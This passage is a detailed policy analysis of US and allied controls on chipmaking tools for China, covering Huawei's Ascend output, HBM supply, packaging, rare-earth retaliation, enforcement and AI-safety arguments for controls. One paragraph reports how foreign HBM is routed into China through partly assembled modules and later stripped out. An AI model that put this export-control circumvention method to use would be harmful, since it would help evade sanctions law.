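China has enough scanners to absorb a lot of this waste. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese buyers acquired close to 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024 alone. Each could in theory make 2.4 million passes a year, where one pass exposes one wafer once. A 7-nanometre wafer needs roughly 100 passes, including repeated exposures, so the 90 machines could handle about two million wafers a year. Fedasiuk and Torres give a figure of "several million", which looks high, since no scanner runs every hour of the year. But Huawei's reported target for 2026 was 1.6 million processor chips, which would take little more than 100,000 wafers even at 15 good chips per wafer. Most of the scanners went to fabs that say they make simpler chips, so the practical limit is how many scanners the government and the fabs turn over to AI.

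Multiple patterning doesn't close the gap in quality. SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold lead until at least 2030.

### Larger clusters of weaker chips

Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 accelerators so closely that they can work almost as one machine, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. A Huawei system planned for late 2026 would link up to 8,192.

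Huawei's larger system has a weaker network than its size suggests. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with every other at full speed, but distant chips in Huawei's system have to share connections. Its performance therefore depends on whether software can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, which works better for some AI models than for others. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips and returned to Nvidia's after Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a run.

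Big clusters also use more electricity. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) describes this as a smaller problem for China, which is adding power supply much faster than the United States. A shortage of accelerators is harder to get around, because all the chips in a cluster of 8,192 weak ones come from the same limited supply.

### Parts and service

Withholding parts and service can work faster than withholding new tools because it affects machines that are already producing. Suppose a fab has 100 scanners and plans to add 20 a year. If it can't buy any more, it still has 100 after a year and makes as many chips as before. If it can buy new ones but a quarter of the old ones fail for lack of service, it has 95. If it can get neither new scanners nor service, it has 75. Every wafer goes through lithography many times, so losing scanners also slows the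 rest of the factory.

Immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months. CNAS argues that cutting off this maintenance would significantly degrade China's fleet within a year, while continued service could keep the machines running for up to 30 years. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate tools and replace parts, and that some experts expect the tools to stop working within a year without those staff.

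ChinaTalk doubts that the fabs would stop. Most of the engineers who service these machines in China are Chinese, hired locally or through subcontractors, and the fabs could employ them directly. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers. A scanner regularly needs a new laser, usually from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to supply a substitute, and unauthorised copies of many parts are on the market. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that SMIC and other fabs already use grey-market and reverse-engineered components to upgrade their older ASML scanners.

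The American ban on servicing advanced Chinese fabs has partly tested what happens when fabs lose toolmakers' support. SMIC lost service from three of the five largest toolmakers, which left some of its tools idle and reduced its output, but it still makes 7-nanometre chips and plans to make more. This is weaker evidence about scanners, which are harder to maintain and which ASML still services. Fabs could also stockpile spare parts before a ban took effect, though TrendForce notes that outside firms may struggle to replace the original makers' precision components and proprietary software.

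### How many AI chips China makes

Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch AI reaches this figure by adding up the number of accelerators that each source of memory could support.

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
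| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Together these chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's share reaches 6%. The smuggling figure is the weakest part of the estimate, because Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two companies that distribute Samsung's memory, and calls it speculative.

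Patel and colleagues had expected much less. In September 2025 they forecast that Chinese HBM would support only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000. Most of the overall difference comes from the 950PR, which Huawei designed to work without that HBM. The 950PR has less than half the memory bandwidth of the 950DT, and Huawei intends it for processing the user's input, the stage of running a model that depends least on bandwidth. The redesign therefore avoided much of the memory limit but made the chip less versatile.

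Huawei's reported plans don't quite fit Epoch AI's estimate. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, citing Bloomberg, reports a plan for up to 1.6 million processor chips ("dies") in 2026. The 910C and the 950 each contain two dies, so 1.5 million accelerators would need at least three million. Stockpiled dies from TSMC could supply some of these, but either Huawei has also raised its plan or Epoch AI's estimate is too high. The Wall Street Journal has since reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million accelerators, which favours the explanation that Huawei raised its plan.

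Other companies add to the Chinese total. Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but it competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and for HBM. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei's production capacity will fall from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027, because Nvidia is growing faster.

### SMIC's advanced wafers

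Estimates of China's capacity for advanced processor chips differ by more than a factor of two. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei's unnamed sources, put China's total output at under 20,000 wafers in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Neither source gives a range. The gap may be partly because SemiAnalysis estimates what the installed tools could process, while Nikkei's figure is what the fabs actually make.

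A second Chinese company, Hua Hong, has reportedly started 7-nanometre production, but heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* forecasts output of only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. SMIC's factories overall ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter, and the company may add tools in existing buildings, TrendForce reports.

Yield is even less certain, because SMIC doesn't publish it. The 20% figure that Fedasiuk and Torres cite is a lower bound for the 5-nanometre process, and the yield for 7-nanometre chips is probably higher.

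Even the pessimistic figures leave enough wafers for Huawei's current output. A wafer holds about 140 chips of the size used in the Ascend 950. If only 20% of them work and 80% of packages succeed, making the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take about 8,000 wafers a month. That is less than half of Nikkei's 20,000, although phone processors and Cambricon's chips need some of the rest.

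### Memory at CXMT

CXMT makes plenty of ordinary memory but little HBM. In another SemiAnalysis report, *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) expect CXMT to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, not far behind the American company Micron. They estimate that only about 5,000 wafers a month went to HBM at the end of 2025, and expect that to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028. They based the estimates on CXMT's filings for its stock market listing, which show that about 99% of its 2025 revenue came from ordinary memory.

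Much of the HBM that CXMT starts to make doesn't work. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of the memory chips pass their tests and that 70% of stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. These assumptions are for stacks of eight chips, and taller stacks would have lower yields.

Newer reports suggest that even these forecasts may be optimistic. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. If that is right, the 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM that Epoch AI forecast may not all appear in 2026. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December Huawei asked prospective customers for its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, to supply their own HBM.

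Prices also point to a memory shortage. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% within two months, to more than $37,000, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The article, which cites Reuters, attributes the increases to the cost of HBM. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000.

Foreign HBM still reaches China despite the American controls. Wang and colleagues describe how intermediaries in other countries build it into partly assembled modules, which they can ship legally because the modules don't count as finished AI processors. Chinese companies then remove the memory and put it on their own accelerators.

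### Packaging plants

Chinese companies are investing heavily in advanced packaging, but nobody has published a good estimate of how many accelerators they can package. TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026) counts nearly ten large projects announced between May and July 2026, worth almost 40 billion yuan (about $6 billion). Some of these projects are for car chips, and many will take years to complete. JCET, China's largest packaging company, plans to open the first phase of its new Shanghai plant in the second half of 2028.

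SJ Semiconductor already mass-produces the kinds of package that AI accelerators use. It planned to raise 4.8 billion yuan on the stock market, mostly for a chip-stacking project, according to TrendForce's *SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Wins IPO Nod as China Bets on Advanced Packaging* (2026). One customer provides more than 70% of its revenue.

Tool controls restrict packaging less than they restrict chip fabrication. Hybrid bonding, for example, is a packaging method that joins stacked chips directly through their copper contacts. Epoch AI counts its bonders and inspection tools, including inspection tools from KLA, Onto and Camtek, as uncontrolled, though a sale to a listed buyer may still need a licence. The main controlled tools etch vertical holes through the silicon and fill them with metal. Tokyo Electron can still sell etching tools where Lam can't. China's share of sales at Besi,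 a Dutch maker of bonders, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

Buying the machines doesn't guarantee good yields. Liao's *Inside China's Advanced Packaging Rush* lists yield control and HBM integration among China's remaining weaknesses. Tom's Hardware warns that stacking could limit HBM supply even if CXMT makes enough good memory chips. In the SemiAnalysis model, though, CXMT loses 65% of its output when making the chips and only 30% of the remainder when stacking them.

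### Which link limits output now

HBM is the tightest constraint at the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both conclude this, and the price rises and Huawei's request to its customers support it. The two models aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI takes its CXMT wafer figures from SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI also assumes that memory remains the tightest constraint until 2028. If processor chips or packaging ran short first, its figures would be upper bounds.

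Epoch AI expects the performance of each chip to matter more by 2028. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and that this ratio will fall to 11 by 2028 as CXMT expands, while Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios gives a total gap of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. The 2026 gap is much wider than the 4% estimate implies because this comparison leaves out smuggled and stockpiled HBM and the 950PR.

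No published estimate isolates the effect of tool controls. The closest is a scenario from Patel and colleagues in which Huawei has enough HBM for all the processor chips that SMIC's advanced lines could make. In that scenario, output in 2026 would be over five million Ascend 910Cs instead of about 300,000. But that difference reflects the whole memory shortage, including the effect of the ban on selling foreign HBM to China. The scenario also takes SMIC's capacity as given, although tool controls may already have reduced it.

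Some of the memory shortage has nothing to do with tools. A wafer produces more than three times as many bits of ordinary memory as of HBM, and ordinary memory currently earns higher margins, so CXMT has a good commercial reason to make little HBM. Its listing prospectus doesn't mention HBM. CXMT also lacks experience in stacking. Missing tools may well lower its yields, and Wang and colleagues suspect they do but don't estimate by how much. Estimating the tool controls' effect would require modeling how many advanced wafers SMIC and CXMT would process, and at what yield, if they could buy any machine they wanted.

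### Controls on tools and controls on finished chips

A control on finished accelerators works within weeks, because it stops products that were about to go into data centres. The licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 hurt the company's results in the same quarter, and Jensen Huang has since said the company's share of the Chinese market is zero. Chinese developers keep the accelerators they already have, and some rent others in data centres abroad, which an export ban on chips doesn't prevent.

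The control on HBM took longer to have an effect. The US government announced it on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped seven million stacks of HBM to China between those dates, and China's stockpile came to 13 million, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of the stockpile in 2026, roughly two years after the announcement.

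Tool controls take even longer to reduce computing power. If an order for a new type of etch or deposition tool is refused, China loses accelerators that would have arrived more than two years later, after the tool's qualification and SMIC's eight-month production time. The delay is shorter if the fab already uses the same model, and longer if it has spare machines in storage.

The effect also lasts longer, because an accelerator adds to a country's compute once, while a tool helps make more accelerators every year. An immersion scanner running at half its theoretical speed could process about 12,000 advanced wafers a year. With 140 chips per wafer, a 20% yield and 80% packaging success, that is enough for about 130,000 Ascend 950s a year, if the fab has all the other tools and enough memory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025),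 a proposal for a treaty to limit AI development, recommends stricter rules for chipmaking equipment than for chips for this reason. Otherwise, a country could join the treaty, build up its factories and then leave.

The same delays apply when a government lifts a control. Nvidia could resume deliveries to China as soon as it had licences and chips to sell, but a Chinese fab that regained access to foreign tools would still have to install and qualify them before it could make more accelerators.

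## The case for and against using tool supply to limit AI computing power

The case for limiting AI through the supply of chipmaking tools depends on several claims. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of advanced chips. A country can't make those chips without certain tools, and it can't replace the tools soon enough to matter. The governments where the toolmakers are based can agree to withhold them and enforce the agreement well enough. The resulting delay is worth the lost sales, influence and goodwill. If one of these claims is wrong, the policy fails or achieves much less than its supporters expect.

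Anthropic, the American AI developer, is among the most prominent supporters of these limits. Its representative Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them "remains the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap in AI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the best-known opponent, argues that tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American technology. Both companies have money at stake because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell to them.

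### How far Chinese models trail

Estimates from November 2026 put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones. The writer Dan Wang gives that range in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* and says the US has about seven times as much computing power as China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also puts the lag at up to nine months. These estimates are close to the average lag since 2023, which Epoch AI calculates as seven months, with a range of four to 14.

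Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, outperformed Anthropic's Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). K3 had briefly seemed to close the gap with US models when it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of coding tests, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported.

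British and American government testers found a wider gap in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which a model had to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest American models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the American models. The tests were preliminary and covered only cyber skills, but those skills matter more than web design to a government worried about military AI.

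All these comparisons use models that developers have released or let others test. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, thinks the true gap may be widening because American companies keep stronger models to themselves.

### How much of the gap comes from compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues most carefully that compute is the main cause. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. The essay considers three ways a poorer lab might make up for the difference.

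A lab with less compute could try to invent better methods faster, but AI labs use most of their compute for experiments, so labs with more of it can test more ideas. It could copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can copy back, especially from Chinese developers that publish their models. Or it could train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI thinks this could reduce the compute needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, an openly published model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training data, using distillation along with other techniques.

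The strongest reply is that Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier despite a shortage of computing power. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts think this only partly explains the labs' progress. The shortage also has causes besides export controls. Kyle Chan of Brookings points to a lack of capital: Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

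Nobody has worked out how many months of the lag are due to compute, but a rough formula shows what is at stake. Let *g* be the yearly growth in the leaders' effective compute, meaning hardware multiplied by gains in efficiency, and let *G* be the follower's remaining disadvantage. Then

lag in months = 12 × log *G* / log *g*

If the annual growth factor *g* is 10, a tenfold compute disadvantage puts the follower a year behind. If distillation makes up a factor of three, the lag falls to about six months, close to what the tests find. Doubling the compute gap adds a little under four months to the lag, or about five if growth is only fivefold a year. These growth rates are assumptions, and the formula leaves out talent and data, but it suggests that even a large change in compute changes the follower's lag by months.

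Epoch AI expects developers to increasingly use their best models to speed up their own research. A company with more compute can run more copies of these models, so its lead in capability could grow even if the compute gap stayed the same.

### What tool controls add to chip controls

China's leading developers still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI. Controls on chipmaking tools therefore have little effect on the models they are training now. The controls limit China's ability to make its own chips, and how much that matters depends on whether it can get foreign ones.

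Chinese firms have had several ways to get access to foreign chips. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China. Tang and Tran (2026) conclude in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that this helps Chinese firms make up for their compute shortage in the short term. Chinese developers have also rented American chips in data centres abroad. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) reports that a new American rule closes the gap that allowed these rentals.

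Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimates how many times larger the installed compute in the United States would be in 2030 than all the compute available to Chinese firms.

| American policy | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent American compute | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict limits on rentals, smuggling and H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

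Slow growth in Chinese chipmaking makes the gap 1.7 times as large as fast growth does under the permissive policy, and 3.4 times as large under the strict one. With the formula above and *g* at 10, the difference is a little under three months under the permissive policy and more than six under the strict one. Tool controls account for only some of this, since Chinese output also depends on yields, memory and money. But the comparison shows that withholding tools achieves much less if the same government allows chip exports to China.

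Tool controls also support the case for withholding chips. Nvidia's defenders argue that if Nvidia can't sell to China, Huawei will take its customers. Adamson, Khan and colleagues reply in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* that Huawei can't replace Nvidia, because tool controls keep it from making AI chips at scale. If they are right, selling etch tools to Chinese fabs would weaken the chip controls within a few years.

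The claim that chipmaking tools cannot be replaced soon enough to matter is sound for EUV scanners and probably for the tools used in the most demanding etch steps. It is weak for planarization tools, which a Chinese supplier already sells in volume.

### Whether the supplying governments would agree

Controls on the most important tools need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan or both. Allen and Goldston (reposted by The Republic of Agora, 2025) found that allies generally have the legal power to restrict advanced chip technology, though many have no equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule. It is harder to get allies to use that power. The MATCH Act would try to force them to act, and the Dutch government opposes it.

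CSIS researchers who favour fewer unilateral controls propose that Washington offer allies incentives to join its export controls. Japan would need a large incentive because it depends on Chinese materials, and Beijing has already used that dependence against it.

### Rare earths and other Chinese counter-pressure

Rare earths are a group of metals used in small amounts in magnets, coatings and electronics. China dominates their processing. Magnets in lithography scanners and ion implanters contain dysprosium, which keeps them strongly magnetic when hot, as Geopolitechs explains. Yttrium compounds line the chambers of etch tools and protect them from the corrosive gases inside. A toolmaker that runs out of either element can't easily finish its machines.

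Beijing's counter-pressure has already changed American policy. During the 2025 trade dispute, the United States restricted exports of chip design software and of ethane, a raw material for plastics, and suspended licences for machine tools and aircraft equipment. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes these measures as bargaining chips. In June, China agreed to issue licences for rare earths, and in return the United States lifted its new controls and allowed licensed exports of Nvidia's H20. Export controls can't hold back a rival's AI for long if the government is willing to trade them away.

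China often responds quickly. Luck and Gray find in *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions* that it has restricted key minerals and metals within days of an American move. It went further in October 2025, claiming authority in Announcement No. 61 over foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths, including those used to make advanced chips. The blog Programmable Mutter argues that Beijing was deliberately copying the American rules on foreign-made products. China suspended the measure a month later under a one-year trade truce.

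Japan has had less relief. On 6 January 2026, China announced controls on exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses. RSIS's *Rare Earth and Southeast Asia* (2026) warns that the licensing procedures can cause sudden shortages and lasting uncertainty. In the first half of 2026, Japan imported only 13 tons of dysprosium, and its imports of a dysprosium alloy and of yttrium oxide fell to roughly a fifth of their level two years earlier, according to TrendForce's *China Rare-Earth Curbs Send Japan Dysprosium Imports Down 82% in 1H26* (2026).

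China has also restricted trade in other chipmaking inputs. In September, Fortune (2026) reported a provisional Chinese trade measure against Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical that deposition tools use to form thin films. Because the measure restricts Japanese sales to China, it also raises costs for Chinese chipmakers. Chinese controls on tungsten have reduced supplies of tungsten hexafluoride, a gas needed to make AI chips. Ma reports in *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?* that the gas's price more than tripled within a year and that two Japanese producers warned they might stop making it.

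These measures arose mainly from a dispute over Taiwan. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military might intervene if China used force against the island. Japan would probably have faced the restrictions even if it had never controlled exports of chipmaking tools, so holding back on tool controls doesn't protect it from them. But a government already short of dysprosium has more reason to avoid a second dispute with China over tools.

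American chipmakers are also vulnerable to supply cutoffs. More than 5% of the equipment and materials they buy originates in China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Even a share as small as 5% can matter because a factory can stand idle for lack of a cheap part.

Toolmakers' combined sales are still setting records despite the shortages. But firms may be using up stockpiles, in which case the damage would come later.

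### The Ajinomoto film

In August 2026, the Japanese food company Ajinomoto reportedly told customers in mainland China that it would cut their supply of a packaging film by 30%. The film, Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), insulates the layers of copper wiring in a substrate, the small board that connects a packaged processor to the rest of the computer. James (2026), in *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*, puts the company's market share at more than 95% and China's self-sufficiency below 5%.

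If Chinese buyers get 95% of their film from Ajinomoto and 5% from domestic makers, the cut removes 28.5% of their total supply. To replace that, the domestic makers would have to increase output nearly sevenfold, and substrate makers haven't yet finished qualifying the domestic film.

The timing suggests retaliation, because the news followed months of Chinese curbs on rare earths. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip ambitions collide with Ajinomoto's 95% grip on ABF film*, calls the film the latest "pressure point" in China's drive for self-reliance. But no order from the Japanese government is publicly known, and there is a good commercial explanation. Wang (2026) reports in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* that Nvidia, AMD and the big cloud companies have been reserving substrate capacity through 2028. A week after the first reports, Song (2026)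 wrote that production lines for the film were full and that Ajinomoto had decided to give AI chips priority.

The commercial explanation fits poorly with Ajinomoto's statement in June, reported by Digital Today, that it could meet demand through 2030. Demand may have exceeded the company's forecast within two months, or the company may have meant only demand from its main customers. It may also have had political reasons that it prefers not to mention.

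Figures on Ajinomoto's deliveries to other customers would help show whether its motive was commercial or political. If it was rationing a scarce film, it would also have cut supplies for ordinary chips in Taiwan and South Korea, and spared Chinese customers that package AI processors. It would have cut Chinese buyers regardless of what they made if it was acting on a political signal. Without those figures, the commercial explanation is better supported. Either way, Chinese substrate makers have the same reason to look for another supplier.

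### Enforcement

Smugglers can carry AI chips in a suitcase. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that smuggling has probably been large enough to undermine US export limits significantly. Chipmaking tools are much easier to police because a scanner fills many crates, its maker usually installs it, and it needs parts and maintenance for years.

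Enforcement of tool controls is weakest after a legal sale, when a fab can repurpose the machine or pass it on. To catch this, officials need to know what happens inside Chinese factories, and they have few ways to find out.

Enforcement also depends on whether officials want to act. American investigators suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of supplying Nvidia computing power to Chinese customers. According to reports that Rhodium Group summarises, the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and let a proposal to put Megaspeed on the Entity List stall for months. The department listed the company on 23 November 2026, after the reports came out.

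### What the delay is for

A delay of some months can be worth a lot or very little, depending on what a government wants it for.

A chip shortage is an imprecise way to hold back Chinese military AI, because Beijing can reserve the chips it has for the armed forces and leave commercial developers without them. Running a model for a military task also takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model. Tool controls would hurt the military mostly by making the best Chinese models worse, so results in hacking are more relevant than the number of accelerators China has.

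Slowing Chinese commercial AI in general is a more realistic aim. Feith argues that strict controls are justified because frontier AI increasingly rewards scale. But controls can hurt American influence as well as toolmakers' sales. CNAS (2025) supports keeping an American lead but warns that Chinese investment could eventually create a supply chain beyond US control, and that America's partners may also look elsewhere if they doubt its reliability. Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, objects that controls presented as a fence around a few critical technologies have spread to much of the chip industry.

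A third group wants time for safety work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk in 2025 that worrying about a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed", and that he worried more about a race between equals. Anthropic has since argued for speed limits on frontier development. According to Rhodium Group, the reasoning is that the United States can slow down only if China does too. Anthropic thinks this is urgent because AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help.

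The argument has two weaknesses. First, export controls don't oblige American developers to use their lead to work on safety, and they might simply go faster. Second, a ban on new tools takes two years or more to reduce China's computing power, while the period Anthropic is concerned about may begin within months. Over that period, controls on finished chips, rentals and perhaps servicing would matter far more than refusing to sell etch tools.

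### Supporting an international limit on training

Under some proposals, countries would agree to cap the compute used in any training run. Restricting tool supply can't enforce such a cap by itself, because a single run needs only a small fraction of existing chips.

Suppose a treaty limited each AI training run to 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and might reach 40% of that in practice. A developer with 29,000 of them would reach the limit in 100 days. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, about 30 times as many. Even if tool controls had cut that output by 90%, the rest would have been enough for three such runs at once.

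Inspectors would therefore have to know where the chips are and who is using them. CNAS has drafted a notification requirement for AI chips, which could provide some of this information. It would work best for new American chips, whose sellers have to obey American law. Unless China took part, it would not cover chips that Chinese companies make at home.

Toolmakers' records could help to find those. A company like ASML knows which factory received each scanner. When its engineers service the machine, they see whether it is still there, how many hours it has run and which parts have worn out. Inspectors could use this information to estimate the most wafers a fab could have processed and compare that with the number it declared. Even one scanner missing from the records would matter, because the roughly 130,000 Ascend 950s it could help make in a year would have more than twice the computing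 power of the H100s needed for the run above.

The five largest toolmakers gave the House Select Committee their sales to each Chinese customer, so the basic data exist. But service logs don't show which chips a fab made or who bought them, and they stop when a fab hires its own service engineers. Chinese toolmakers' records would be available only with Beijing's consent. Restricting tool supply also conflicts with using it to monitor fabs, because a foreign company that may no longer sell to or service a Chinese fab soon stops knowing what is happening inside it.

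### When to use a chokepoint

Cutting off a buyer gives it a reason to find another source, so using a chokepoint weakens it. A chokepoint also weakens if the buyer is already looking for other sources. The right time to act depends on whether it would weaken faster with a cutoff or without one.

Suppose a country needs ten years to develop a substitute for a foreign tool if it can keep buying that tool, but only seven if it can't, because its fabs then have to work with domestic suppliers. If the country starts work now and the seller's government blocks sales immediately, the shortage lasts seven years. If the government waits five years, the country will have done half the work, and the shortage will last half as long, three and a half years.

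If a country would start developing its own chipmaking tools only after being cut off, the shortage would last seven years whenever it began, so the government considering export controls loses nothing by waiting. Its companies keep their sales in the meantime, and it can still threaten to cut off supply in an emergency.

China in 2026 is much closer to the determined buyer, since its plans for domestic tools predate the main controls. But the two cases can overlap. CSET attributes the recent gains of Chinese toolmakers to both state funding and the incentive created by American and allied restrictions. Acting early gains the most time for scanners, where a Chinese substitute is furthest away. It gains almost no time for planarization tools, and it leaves the rest of that market to the domestic supplier.

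The same logic applies to China's controls, which RSIS expects to push Japan to develop rare-earth processing in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. China has effectively banned exports of the processing equipment, which Programmable Mutter interprets as an attempt to preserve its chokepoint for as long as possible.

### Broad, narrow and conditional controls

A broad control, which the House Select Committee favours, bans the sale of nearly all advanced tools to a whole country. Regulators don't have to guess what a fab will do with a machine, and a chipmaker can't evade the ban by ordering through an unlisted sister company. A broad control also has the largest side effects. Chinese factories that make chips for cars and washing machines would lose their tool suppliers, as would the makers of AI processors, and allies would have to give up sales that pose little risk. Chinese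 companies that make the easier-to-build tools would gain every customer at home.

A narrow control covers only the tools that are hardest to make, above all scanners, and the optics and lasers inside them. China could still buy etch and deposition tools, which has the advantage that Naura and AMEC would have to compete with Lam and Tokyo Electron for fabs' orders and would gain less production experience. The risk is that China already owns hundreds of older immersion scanners and could build new AI chip lines around them. A narrow policy would therefore have to cover servicing and older models too, as the Dutch experience with the NXT:1980i suggests, which would make it considerably broader and much more expensive for ASML.

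The third possibility is to sell under conditions. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, propose this for finished chips. They argue that Washington should manage China's total compute instead of trying to keep it a chip generation behind, as current rules do, because many weaker chips can provide as much compute as fewer advanced ones. A tool supplier could require a fab to keep the machine in one factory, admit inspectors, and report its output of AI processors. If the fab broke the terms, the supplier would withdraw parts and service.

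Attaching conditions to tool sales would preserve revenue and keep foreign engineers inside Chinese fabs, where they can see how the machines are used. But a tool keeps producing chips after the seller leaves, so the seller can't enforce a limit just by stopping deliveries, as a chip seller can. Enforcement would depend on the fabs' need for service, which Chinese fabs have been learning to do without. Beijing would also have to admit inspectors, which it has little reason to do unless American fabs accept them as well.

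Rhodium Group thinks the United States will probably adopt none of these consistently. Fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House are likely to keep policy moving between permissive and strict. For tools, this may be the worst course, because Chinese fabs respond to each threat of a ban by stockpiling and trying domestic machines, and when the United States backs down they can buy more foreign ones until the next threat.
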